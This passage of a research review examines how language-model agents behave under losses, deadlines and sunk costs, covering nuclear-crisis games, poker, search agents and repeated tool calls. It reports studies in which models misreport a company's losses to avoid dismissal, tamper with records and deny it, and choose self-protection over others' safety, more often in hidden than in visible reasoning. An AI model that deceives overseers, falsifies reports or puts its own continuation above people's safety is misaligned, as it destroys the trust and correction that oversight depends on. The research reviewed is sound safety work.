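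The prompt doesn't specify whether a player who loses $10 with only $1 still owes the other $9, so either reading is possible. If the player does owe it, starting with gold in the short game gives an expected balance of $2, compared with $4 for silver. An owner who has to cover the agent's debts faces these same expected balances. A clearer version of the experiment would state who pays the $9, repeat each prompt many times, and vary the number of rounds.

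### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied deadlines in a much more complex game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total.

In every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, but the software gave each one a score, such as 80 for a major conventional attack, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side with the higher score gained territory, and a lead of five points won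 the game outright.

Nine games had no deadline other than a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. The table leaves out wins in games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Mean action score, no deadline | Mean action score, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
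| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Only GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive with a deadline, using nuclear weapons in all of its games, compared with 17% of its games without one. The mean scores are a rough measure, because a few extreme choices can raise them a lot. For example, ten turns at 80 and one at 850 average 150.

One game closely matches the first worked example. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of a contest for mineral rights, in which the side with more territory would take everything. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

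This was a sound decision under the rules of the game, because a model that is behind on the last turn will lose anyway and the scoring doesn't penalize destruction. The citizens of a real country would object to the same decision, much as the owner in the first example would prefer to keep the 50.

As Payne acknowledges, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the deadline, because games with and without deadlines used different stories. The stories without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in global power. Those with deadlines included one in which the other side was about to launch a nuclear attack and one in which defeat meant imprisonment or execution for the country's leaders. The prompt for the second also included the line "all options must be considered". Any of these differences could have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive. Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier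 rounds of the nuclear-attack story, in which nothing enforced the deadline. Those rounds would be a better comparison, but Payne gives no figures for them.

Some of the most extreme choices also came well before the deadline. Half of the twelve games ended more than two turns early. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of a 15-turn game, after the prompt had told it that the side that struck first would probably survive. This was the only time any model deliberately chose that option. GPT-5.2 twice chose less extreme actions but reached the same level because the software sometimes escalated nuclear actions at random to simulate accidents.

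It is harder to tell whether falling behind made the models take more risk. In the games without deadlines, Claude and Gemini averaged about 410 when they escalated from a losing position and GPT-5.2 averaged 318, but Payne gives no matching figures for winning positions. GPT-5.2 mostly stayed restrained as it lost ground in these games, even though a five-point deficit would end the game, so the prospect of elimination was not enough to make it gamble. It may have taken more risk in the games with deadlines because a fixed final turn made defeat more obvious, or because the stories were more alarming.

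No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The rules gave the models little reason to concede, because the less aggressive side lost territory.

### Agents threatened with dismissal

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined misconduct under a threat of termination. They had a language model manage a company's financial records and report each year's results to the board. In the prompt, they warned the model that the company would dismiss it after consecutive losses, and suggested that nobody might be fully monitoring its work. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in each of the next three.

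Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1, GLM-4.5 and a reasoning version of Qwen3) each completed the task five times. All 20 runs produced accurate reports in the profitable years. The number of runs that misrepresented the results was 7 in the first loss-making year, 10 in the second and 14 in the third. In some of these runs the model also tampered with the underlying records, and three of the four models later denied doing so.

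The increase is consistent with the models responding to a growing risk of dismissal. But the losses and the threat of dismissal came together, and Lu and colleagues do not report a version with the same losses but no threat. An agent might also misreport a loss because it infers that the board wants good news. Comparing the same loss-making years with and without the threat would separate these explanations.

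Misreporting resembles gambling for resurrection in that an agent that expects dismissal for an honest report may have little more to lose if someone discovers a false one. However, the task gave no probability of discovery and no penalty for it, so we can't calculate whether misreporting was a good gamble, even from the agent's point of view. The experiment measures willingness to break rules more than risk seeking.

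Lu and colleagues also wrote 1,000 scenarios in which an AI system could either act properly and risk being shut down, or protect itself by harming others. They asked 20 models to write two sets of thoughts, one to show users and one to keep hidden, each ending in a choice. GPT-5-Chat chose self-protection in 93% of its hidden answers and 1% of its visible ones. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3% of its hidden answers, although it refused to answer in about a third of cases.

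Asking for hidden thoughts probably inflates these rates, because it invites the model to write a character with something to hide. When Lu and colleagues instead asked three small models for a single answer, the models made self-protective choices much less often. Llama 3.1 8B made them in 4% of single answers, compared with 46% of its hidden answers, and Qwen3-8B made them in 8%, compared with 26%.

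The single-answer version also allows a more controlled comparison, in which Lu and colleagues added a short passage to the same scenarios. The passage said that the mission was the most important thing and that a model that had been shut down was useless. Self-protective choices rose from 8% to 46% for Qwen3-8B, from 4% to 10% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 6% to 14% for a small DeepSeek model. Nothing else in the scenarios changed, so the added text must have caused the increase. But the passage stressed both the goal and the threat, so we cannot tell which of them mattered.

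The next experiment used steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's internal activations. Adding a direction associated with self-preservation made self-protective choices more common, and subtracting it made them less common. Very strong steering could harm the model's general performance.

### Poker with smaller stacks

Other models became more careful when their resources shrank. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet all their chips at any time. They measured how often each model voluntarily entered a hand before the shared cards appeared, and how often it raised at that stage. GPT-5.4 entered the most hands, about 45%, while the three most cautious models entered between 18% and 23%.

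In the first test, six copies of one model played with 1,000 chips each. The larger of the two forced bets that start every hand rose in three steps from 10 to 200 chips. The average change per step, in percentage points, was:

| Model | Hands entered | Hands raised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −3.9 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.3 | −3.7 |
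| Qwen3.6 Plus | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.3 | −0.1 |

In the second test, one player had only 500 or 100 chips while the others kept 1,000. Most models entered fewer hands with a smaller stack. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less often when it had 100 chips. Gemini's play hardly changed in either test. Rong and colleagues conclude that most models play more cautiously, rather than desperately, when they are short of resources.

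Caution may not be the better strategy here. When the forced bets are 100 and 200 chips, every hand starts with 300 chips in the pot, nearly a third of a player's stack, so players have a good reason to raise and try to win the pot immediately. The models may have played cautiously because the stakes were higher, without working out what each hand was worth.

The rules of poker may explain much of the contrast with the coin game. A player with $1 in the coin game can win $10 but lose only $1, whereas a poker player with 100 chips can win at most 100 from each opponent. A small stack limits the poker player's gains as well as losses, so reckless bets have no comparable reward.

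A small stack also probably didn't bring a player closer to termination. In several of the sample hands that Rong and colleagues publish, players still have full stacks dozens of hands into a session, which suggests that the software restored everyone's chips after each hand. If so, a player who lost everything could still play the remaining hands. The survival-bandit analysis predicts caution when an agent has a small budget and a long future to protect, so that explanation would not apply here.

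The models also could not tell that they were behind. Each prompt described only the current hand, so a model with 100 chips had no record of having lost the other 900. The prompt also contained no target, deadline or threat, and it presented the game as a research simulation. The nuclear-crisis and dismissal prompts, by contrast, described the consequences of failure in dramatic terms.

The poker models are also newer than those in the other studies, so a general change in behaviour between model generations could explain part of the difference. Researchers could check this by giving the same models the same cards and 100 chips under two sets of instructions, one with no goal and one requiring them to reach 200 chips within five hands.

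## Sunk costs in a single decision

A poker player with 100 chips left should play them the same way whether or not they have already lost 900, unless they learned something about their opponents from the earlier hands. The lost chips are a sunk cost. The sunk-cost fallacy is continuing with something because of the money, time or effort already spent on it.

### The rule and an example

The sunk cost fallacy violates the rule that a project is worth continuing only if its remaining benefit exceeds its remaining cost. If a company has spent $8 million on a project that will be worth $2 million on completion, it should finish the project only if the remaining cost is below $2 million.

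| Cost to finish | Total result if the company stops | Total result if it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | −$8 million | −$9 million |
| $1 million | −$8 million | −$7 million |

The company should stop if it still needs $3 million and continue if it needs $1 million. The $8 million already spent lowers both results equally, so it can't affect which is better. Finishing can be right even for a project that loses money overall. A manager who refuses to spend the last $1 million because the project has wasted so much is also basing the decision on past spending.

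The company should also count anything it could recover by stopping. If it could sell the unfinished work for $1.5 million, it should stop even if finishing costs only $1 million, because finishing would bring in $1 million more than it costs, which is less than the company would get from the sale.

Prospect theory can't explain why anyone would spend the $3 million in this example, since a loss of $9 million is worse than a loss of $8 million from any reference point. It can explain some cases that involve risk, by the same mechanism as loss chasing. Suppose another $3 million buys a 25% chance of a product worth $11 million, just enough to recover everything spent. Continuing loses $250,000 on average. But a manager who measures gains and losses from the day the project began would continue, because stopping has a value of about −14.0 and continuing about −13.9 (using the 1992 parameters,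 with amounts in millions and no probability weighting). A manager who measures from today would stop, because continuing has a value of about −2.9 and stopping has a value of zero.

### When past spending is relevant

Past spending can be evidence about the future. If the company budgeted $5 million and has spent $8 million, its estimate that $1 million more will finish the job deserves less trust. The evidence can also favour continuing, for example when expensive research has shown that the hardest part of a design works.

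Spending also tends to bring a project closer to completion, which lowers the remaining cost. A bridge that is 90% complete is often worth finishing because only 10% of the work remains. Money that produced no progress does not lower the remaining cost, so it gives no such reason to continue.

Finally, stopping can damage a reputation. A builder who abandons one contract may lose later customers, and should count those losses because they are still to come. However, the reputation at stake may be the manager's. A manager who continues a bad project to avoid admitting a mistake may be acting sensibly for themselves while harming the company.

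*Rationalizing the Past* (Eyster, 2002) models people who dislike knowing that a different past choice would have been better. They then make choices that make the earlier one look right, so the model predicts that someone who invested too much will keep investing too much, and someone who invested too little will keep investing too little. People may be entitled to spend their own money on this kind of consistency, but the owner of a project has no reason to pay for it when an agent makes the decisions.

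### Evidence from people

The psychologist Barry Staw published the standard experiment in 1976. Participants played a financial executive who gave research money to one of a company's two divisions, learned how that division had done, and then divided a second sum between the two. They were most likely to favour the original division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. Staw called this escalation of commitment, a term that now covers putting more into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it or is responsible for it.

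In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked 108 people to imagine running an airline that could spend $1 million on developing a plane, although a competitor already had a better one. When the money would complete a $10 million project that was 90% finished, 85% chose to spend it, compared with 17% when development of the same plane had not started. Conlon and Garland (1993) argued that people may also value finishing something that is nearly complete, so sunk costs may not explain the whole difference.

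Evidence also comes from people spending their own money. In a penny auction, every bid costs a nonrefundable fee. Augenblick (2015), in *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*, calculated that the expected profit from each bid should be zero, but found that auctioneers' profit margins averaged above 50% across 166,000 auctions. Bidders' behaviour fitted a model in which they are reluctant to waste the fees they have already paid. They learned to correct the mistake, but slowly.

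### A model as investor and adviser

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted Staw's task for o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They ran four experiments with 6,500 trials in total.

In the first experiment, the model played a financial executive with $20 million to divide between a consumer division and an industrial one. Five years earlier, one of them had received $10 million. In half of the 2,000 trials the model had made that investment itself, after reading ten years of financial data, and in the other half a predecessor had made it. The average amounts that the model gave to the division with the earlier investment were:

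| Who made the first investment | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model gave less money to a failing option it had chosen itself than to one it had inherited, which is the opposite of escalation. It never gave more than $8 million to its own failing choice.

When the model had made the first investment, the prompt also warned it that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgment. That warning alone might make a model abandon a failing division more decisively, whoever had chosen the division, so the half-million difference may not be an effect of responsibility.

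The experiment also can't rule out a small sunk-cost effect. The first investment was always $10 million, so the results don't show whether a larger one would have mattered. In every version, at least one division had already received money, so it is unclear whether $4.65 million is more than the model would have given to an equally weak division with no earlier investment.

In the second experiment, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment alone and now planned either to reinvest in the same division or to switch to the other. Barkett and colleagues report how often the model showed "support":

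| Results so far | Plan to reinvest | Plan to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5.6% | 85.8% |
| Bad | 0% | 12.6% |

These numbers are strange on either reading of "support". If it means agreeing with the vice president, the model usually endorsed taking money away from a successful division but usually opposed taking it from a failing one. If it means favouring the original division, the model disagreed with most proposals after good results, whichever plan the vice president put forward. Only the 0% is clear, because on both readings the model never backed a plan to put more money into a failing division.

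### Two agents deciding together

In the third experiment, two models exchanged three rounds of messages before dividing the money. In every case, the first investment had gone badly and the prompt stressed responsibility for it. In one version, one model played a vice president who made the decision, and the other played an assistant who could only advise. Barkett and colleagues counted 115 of 249 decisions (46.2%) in this version as escalation. In the other version, the models were peers and decided jointly, and 249 of 251 decisions (99.2%) counted as escalation.

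This is a large change from the first experiment if escalation means giving the failing division more than half of the money, because by that measure a single model never escalated there after its own bad investment. But the main text does not define the threshold, and some of the figures conflict. The paper gives the average share of the money that went to the consumer division as 0.462 under the hierarchy and 0.992 between peers, which are the same numbers as the escalation rates. It gives the overall average as 0.487, but two groups of almost equal size with those averages would have an overall average of about 0.73. The escalation counts match the reported statistical test, so the error may be only in the averages.

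Even if the counts are right, the cause is uncertain. Two copies of one model are likely to agree, and three rounds of agreement could turn a slight preference into a lopsided decision. The average gap between the two divisions was $12.7 million out of $20 million, which fits this explanation. The discussion might also have led the models to favor a turnaround plan for reasons unrelated to past spending. Barkett and colleagues did not run the discussions with a successful division or an inherited investment, either of which would help to separate these possibilities. Letting one model deliberate for as long as the pair did would also help.

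The result is still a reason not to assume that a second agent will catch the first one's mistakes. But it comes from one model and one business case, so it is weak evidence that peers are generally worse than hierarchies.

### A character with a stake in the failing division

In the fourth experiment, the model played a vice president of finance who had championed one division for over twenty years, and that division was now declining while its rival gained momentum. The character held stock options tied to the failing division, feared for their job and reputation, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. The model's instructions were to divide $50 million as a leader facing sunk costs and concerns about their legacy. Across 2,000 trials, the failing division received 69% of the money on average, and at least 60% in 97% of trials.

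In this experiment, the model read about a character's past and chose what that character would do. It had made no earlier decision itself. Howard, Sehl and colleagues (2024) note in *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind* that people often expect themselves and others to be biased by sunk costs. A model could learn this expectation from human writing and portray the executive as biased, without having the bias when it decides for itself.

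The character also has a financial reason to favour the division, because their options lose value if it fails. Giving it $34 million could therefore benefit the character and hurt the company, with no fallacy involved. Barkett and colleagues compared the answers only with an even split and never removed the options, the divorce or the long history, so the experiment can't identify which of these mattered.

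The answers also vary suspiciously little. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60%. At least a quarter of the answers must equal each figure, and the overall average is almost exactly what it would be if nearly every answer were one or the other. A model has no obvious reason to keep choosing such unrounded numbers, so they may come from something in the prompt or from the software that read the answers. Whatever the cause, this repetition makes the 2,000 answers much weaker evidence than the same number of varied answers would be.

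The experiment does support the claim that a prompt can make a model favour a failing project, much as a loss-averse personality made Li and colleagues' trading agents stick with disappointing strategies. Companies often give an agent a job title and a backstory, and a backstory that includes loyalty to a particular project may affect the agent's advice about whether to end it.

### Tests that find little or no effect

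Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested sunk costs more directly. The model was gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and it had to decide whether to continue a project. Some versions of the prompt included a sentence about earlier investment and others left it out. Bose repeated this comparison in twelve conditions, which varied three things:

- whether the story was a textbook case or an invented project
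- whether the prompt named the psychological effect or presented a routine task
- whether the model had no assigned personality, an agreeable one or a sceptical one

In nine of the twelve conditions, the sentence did not change how often the model continued. In the other three, the difference was at most 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in Bose's summary of research on people.

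Memorisation is unlikely to explain this result, since a model that imitated the famous studies would have shown the effect. The same model showed a framing effect of 62 points when the prompt named the framing experiment and 2 points when it did not, but naming the sunk-cost experiment had no such influence.

However, the prompts also stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which makes the question too easy to reveal a small bias. Suppose a model treats 5% of past spending as an extra benefit of continuing. In the first example, with $8 million spent, it would continue if finishing cost up to $2.4 million, when the correct limit is $2 million. It would decide wrongly only when finishing cost between $2 million and $2.4 million, so the bias would not show up in a test at $1 million or $3 million. To detect it, researchers would have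 to set the remaining cost slightly above the remaining benefit and then vary the amount already spent.

Bose also cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro, in which the sunk-cost effect was weak or negligible in all eight models tested. This result and the first experiment by Barkett and colleagues suggest that a large sunk-cost effect is uncommon when a model makes one decision in a neutral role.

Broader collections of bias tests add less evidence than their size suggests. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases on 20 models, all of which are now old. Its test for escalation of commitment describes a past decision, gives evidence that it was wrong, and asks how likely the model is to change it. One version attributes the decision to the model and the other to somebody else. GPT-4o scored 0.12 on a scale from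 −1 to 1. A model that answered 70% for its own decision and 80% for somebody else's would get about the same score.

This test measures responsibility rather than sunk costs, because it never varies the amount already spent. On related tests of status quo bias and the disposition effect, the 20 models on average leaned strongly toward change, the opposite of the human tendency.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused these tests on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. It reports only the average shift across all 30 biases, which was between 2.7 and 7.7 percentage points, and biases in opposite directions can cancel out in that average. It also says Malberg and colleagues found that models recommend continuing failing projects when a prompt mentions sunk costs, but the escalation test does not support that claim.

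### How a bias can grow over time

A bias too small to detect in one decision could still affect an agent that repeatedly decides whether to continue. Models seem to differ more in longer tasks. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game in which players can persist with a goal they should abandon. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people, while other models ranged from extremely low to extremely high persistence. Most of the search agents in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) became less likely to change strategy after a series of dead ends.

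Kawase and Nakayoshi (2026), in *Sequential Selling with Sunk Cost Bias*, calculated how much money this bias can lose a seller. A seller has T days to sell a car and receives one offer per day. Keeping the car for another day costs c, and the seller must accept the last day's offer. An unbiased seller accepts an offer if it is at least the average result of waiting minus c.

A biased seller feels an additional loss from selling, equal to a fraction k of the holding costs paid so far. (Kawase and Nakayoshi call this fraction λ, but it is unrelated to loss aversion.) By day t, the seller has paid c(t − 1), so selling feels worse by kc(t − 1). The effect of this feeling depends on what the seller expects to feel later:

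| Type of seller | Expectation | Behaviour | Largest possible loss from the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | The feeling will be gone tomorrow | Demands a higher price every day | kc(T − 1)(T − 2)/2 |
| Naive | The feeling will stay as it is today | Same as an unbiased seller | 0 |
| Sophisticated | The feeling will grow with each day's cost | Sells early, as if each day cost (1 + k)c | kc(T − 1) |

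The naive seller behaves correctly because the feeling makes selling today and selling later look worse by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Similarly, an agent that writes about how much effort it has already spent may still be making the right decisions, so researchers need to check whether that effort changes its choices.

In one example, the seller has 12 days, each day costs 1, k is 1, and every offer between 0 and 8 is equally likely. An unbiased seller accepts anything above about 4 at first and earns 5.00 on average. The sophisticated seller accepts anything above about 2.3 and earns 4.76. The optimistic seller wants about 4 on the first day, 5 on the second and 6 on the third. From the sixth day on, this seller wants more than 8, which nobody will offer, and so has to wait for the last day. This happens about one time in five, and the seller then loses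 7 on average, which lowers the overall average to 3.12.

The optimistic seller's largest possible loss grows roughly with the square of the number of days, because the bias grows daily and each day the seller can turn down an offer that is better than waiting by as much as the bias. With k at 0.1 and a daily cost of 1, the loss can reach 5.5 over 12 days and 485 over 100 days.

These worst cases occur only if every day's offer tempts the seller to wait. In the 12-day example, reducing k from 1 to 0.1 cuts the average loss from 1.88 to about 0.005, because a good offer nearly always arrives before the bias grows. A small bias is therefore dangerous mainly when good chances to stop are rare, or when each one looks only slightly worse than continuing.

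A higher daily cost can help the optimistic seller. If there is no final day and each day costs 1, the seller in this example has about a 20% chance of never selling and so paying forever. If each day costs 4, the seller accepts any first offer and earns 4 on average.

An earlier model is closer to the situation of an agent working on a project. In *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues (2021) studied someone who pays for each step toward a goal and receives a fixed reward only on reaching it. Kawase and Nakayoshi report that in this model the optimistic type's shortfall can grow exponentially with the size of the project, because later steps can cost much more than earlier ones. The sophisticated type never loses more than k/(1 + k) of the reward, which is half of it when k is 1.

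Neither model has been fitted to the behaviour of a language model, so we do not know which type an agent would resemble. Its written plans might help to show this, because an optimistic agent would keep planning to stop after one more attempt and then put off stopping when that attempt failed.

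## How a record of failed work affects an agent's next step

In Bose's one-off questions, a sentence about past spending hardly changed the model's decisions. But an agent well into a task has a full record of its failed steps in its context. Such agents do sometimes persist with a failing approach, though sunk cost is only one possible reason.

### Four explanations for persistence

If an agent makes ten searches about the wrong person and then an eleventh, it may be continuing because of the effort already spent, which would be a sunk-cost effect. If agents resemble the people in Staw's experiment, this effect should be strongest when the agent is responsible for the earlier work.

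It may also be copying the pattern of its context, since a text with ten similar searches is likely to continue with another one.

A third possibility is that the context has become so long that the model loses track of the question or of approaches it hasn't tried. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites evidence that extra length alone lowers performance, even when the added text is blank space.

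Finally, the agent may continue because it has found something that makes its approach look promising. It is then judging the approach by its prospects, and that judgment can be wrong without being biased.

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing the record and seeing whether the agent persists less:

| Explanation | Replace the failed steps with neutral ones of equal length | Attribute the work to someone else | Describe the failed steps briefly in other words |
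|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost (with responsibility) | Less persistence | Less persistence | No change |
| Copying | Less persistence | No change | Less persistence |
| Long context | No change | No change | Less persistence |
| Reasonable belief | Less persistence | No change | No change, if the description keeps the evidence |

An agent can persist for several of these reasons at once, so real results may be mixed.

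### Dead ends in a search task

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu gave models questions about 200 small fictional worlds. Because every name was invented, the models could not answer from memory. One question asks which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four short documents lead to the answer: the curator came from an observatory's delegation, Dagny Hollman led that delegation, Hollman later left to start an organization, and that organization is named in its records as Cobalt Laboratories. Another chain of documents leads from the event's organizing committee to a person named Ilsa Kalvane and a company called Meridian Analytics, but never to the answer.

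The agent could take up to 12 actions, each either a search or opening a document. Before it began, Xiao and Yu added to its context ten searches along the dead end, written as if the agent had made them. These searches did not count toward the 12 actions. In a second version, the ten searches concerned unrelated documents, with the same number of results and nearly the same length. A third version had no history. Xiao and Yu recorded a switch if at least one of the agent's new searches returned mostly documents from the correct route.

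Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of worlds with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. The total drop therefore splits into two parts:

(100 − 87) + (87 − 23.5) = 13 + 63.5 = 76.5 points

The 13 points are the effect of having any ten steps in the context, and the 63.5 points are the additional effect of the dead end. The other eight models switched in every world with the neutral history, so their whole drop comes from the dead end:

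| Model | Drop in switching due to the dead end (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | 55.3 to 70.1 |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | 12.4 to 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | 10.3 to 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 4.4 to 12.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | 4.0 to 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 to 11.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 2.1 to 9.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 0.9 to 7.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | −1.9 to 1.9 |

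Most models still switched most of the time. A more capable model was not necessarily more flexible, since the drop for Opus 5 was about twice as large as the drop for Haiku 4.5.

Context length explains little of this effect, because the neutral history was just as long and had no effect on eight of the nine models. Qwen, the exception, changed by 13 points, but it may have been copying the pattern of its context rather than reacting to the length. After ten searches about unrelated people, a model that copies the pattern would look up more of them.

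The comparison does not separate the other three explanations. Only the dead-end history contains leads, so an agent that has read about the committee behind the Norwick Trials might reasonably look further into it, or conclude that Meridian Analytics is the answer. Xiao and Yu could test this by adding a document that rules out the route. An agent that persists because the route looks promising should then switch, whereas one that is copying the history would continue.

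The measure of switching is also rough. It counts an agent that answers immediately, without a new search, as persisting, though the agent may just be hasty. It also doesn't capture delay, because an agent that spends most of its budget on the dead end and then makes a single good search still counts as having switched.

Xiao and Yu also tried shorter dead ends of two and five steps, and Qwen's switching fell sharply even after two. Two steps is very little effort, so a misleading lead or a copied pattern seems a more natural explanation than reluctance to waste work.

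### Whether it matters whose work it was

The most direct test of the sunk-cost explanation comes from Xiao and Yu, who varied who was said to have done the work. They rewrote the dead-end searches as a list, with one line per step, and placed it before the question. One version described the list as the agent's own work so far, and the other described it as notes from a previous assistant.

None of the ten models in this test switched detectably more or less often when the work was someone else's rather than their own. For eight of them, the data were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Qwen switched 8 points less often when the work was someone else's, which is the opposite of what would be expected if responsibility for the work made a model less likely to switch, but this difference was not statistically significant.

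If these agents persisted for the same reason as Staw's participants, they should have abandoned the work more readily when told it was someone else's. They did not, which is evidence against a human-like sunk-cost effect and fits better with copying or a reasonable belief. This does not rule out a general dislike of waste, which could extend to a predecessor's searches.

However, most of the models probably persisted too rarely for the test to show whether ownership matters. The intervals for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol run from −1.9 to 1.9 points, which is what the statistical method gives when 200 trials all have the same outcome in both versions. These models usually switched even after the full dead-end history, so they probably switched every time after the short list. If so, the evidence against an effect of responsibility comes mainly from Qwen.

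Opus 5 switched in 85% of worlds after the full history and, by the same inference, apparently in all of them after the list. Copying would explain the difference, because the list no longer looks like a series of tool calls. But the difference could also arise because the list is shorter and leaves out most of the search results, which may have contained the tempting leads.

Labeling work as a model's own may also do little to create a sense of ownership. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), a study of models that check code and computer actions for risks, found that stating who wrote a piece of code barely changed a model's rating of it. The rating changed much more when the model had produced the code earlier in the same conversation.

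In some settings, labelling earlier work as the model's own can affect what it does next. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities and then let it revise its answer after advice from a fictitious second model. It changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see that answer, compared with 33% when the prompt hid it. The tendency to stick with a visible answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. This is not clear evidence of a sunk-cost effect, though, because an answer is not an investment and a model may have good reason to trust its own answers more than another model's.

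### When the agent does the failed work itself

An invented history is a limited test of sunk costs because the agent did not choose any of the steps or use its own resources on them. Xiao and Yu therefore ran an exploratory version with no invented steps. The search tool favored dead-end documents for the agent's first five searches and then returned to normal, within the same limit of 12 calls.

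In many trials, the agent never made a sixth search because it had already answered or used up its calls. Opus 5 made a sixth search in 199 of 200 trials, but Qwen did so in only 25. In the trials with a sixth search, the switching rate ranged from 49% for Haiku 4.5 to 99% for MiniMax M2.5, and was around 80% for most models. Qwen, which had persisted most after the invented history, switched in 24 of its 25 trials.

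These percentages are hard to compare with the earlier ones. The agents that kept searching may have been the ones already more likely to abandon the dead end, which would make switching look more common than it is. The experiment also had no matched group whose first five searches returned neutral documents. It therefore doesn't show whether an agent's own failed work discourages switching more than an invented record does.

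### Repeating a call that has just failed

The clearest evidence for copying comes from a narrower kind of persistence, in which an agent repeats the exact command that just failed. Agent software normally adds the failed command and its error message to the context, on the assumption that the model will learn from them. Gumaan (2026) tested this assumption in *Feedback That Backfires*, using six small open models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The tasks were to use simulated office tools, such as a contact list and a calendar, and to repair short Python programs.

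Gumaan measured how likely each model was to write a particular failing call, first without any record of the attempt and then with the call and its error message in the context. The record made the same call more likely in all six models. In the office tasks, the failed call's share of the probability, measured against the correct call and two other wrong ones, rose from 6% to 54%. If the software had always picked the most likely next word, the models would have reproduced the failed call exactly in an average of 19% of cases, compared with none without the record. That rate ranged from 43% for the smallest model to zero for two of the others.

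The record contains both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate them, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that only acknowledged the call. On a logarithmic scale, the two effects add up:

effect of the whole record = effect of the call with a neutral reply + effect of reporting the failure

In the office tasks, the average total was about 17.4, of which the presence of the call accounted for 14.5 (83%) and the error message for 2.8. (Each unit multiplies the probability by about 2.7, and the figures don't add exactly because of rounding.) The error message may have made repetition more likely because it named the tool and its inputs again. In program repair, the error message made repetition slightly less likely, so its meaning had some effect on the models, but the presence of the failed program in the context had a far larger effect.

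This is why Gumaan attributes the repetition to the surface form of the call, meaning its exact wording, and not to a failure to understand the error. Several further results support this:

- A shorter or more detailed error message made no measurable difference, but quoting the failed call a second time made repetition more likely.
- An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not lower the probability of repeating one.
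- Replacing the call with a brief description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks. With the usual record, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. Blocking the model from writing the same text again cut this to 8%. Replacing failed calls with descriptions cut it to 16%, though this drop was not statistically significant. Neither change led the model to complete more tasks, because it also made many errors unrelated to repetition.

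Deleting the failed attempt from the context raised the share of repeats to 80%. The software always picked the likeliest next word, so the model made the same call again when its earlier context was restored. Sunk cost cannot explain these repeats, because the context contained no trace of the earlier effort.

These findings may not fully apply to more capable agents. The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, and all six models are much smaller than those in Xiao and Yu's study. Continuing a strategy with new searches also differs from repeating a call word for word, because the model must extend a pattern rather than copy text.

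### Errors in the record of larger models

Larger models can also do worse after seeing their own errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total. On each turn, the model was given a word, looked up its value in a list and added it to the total. The researchers then rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. They marked a new answer correct if the model had added the right value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

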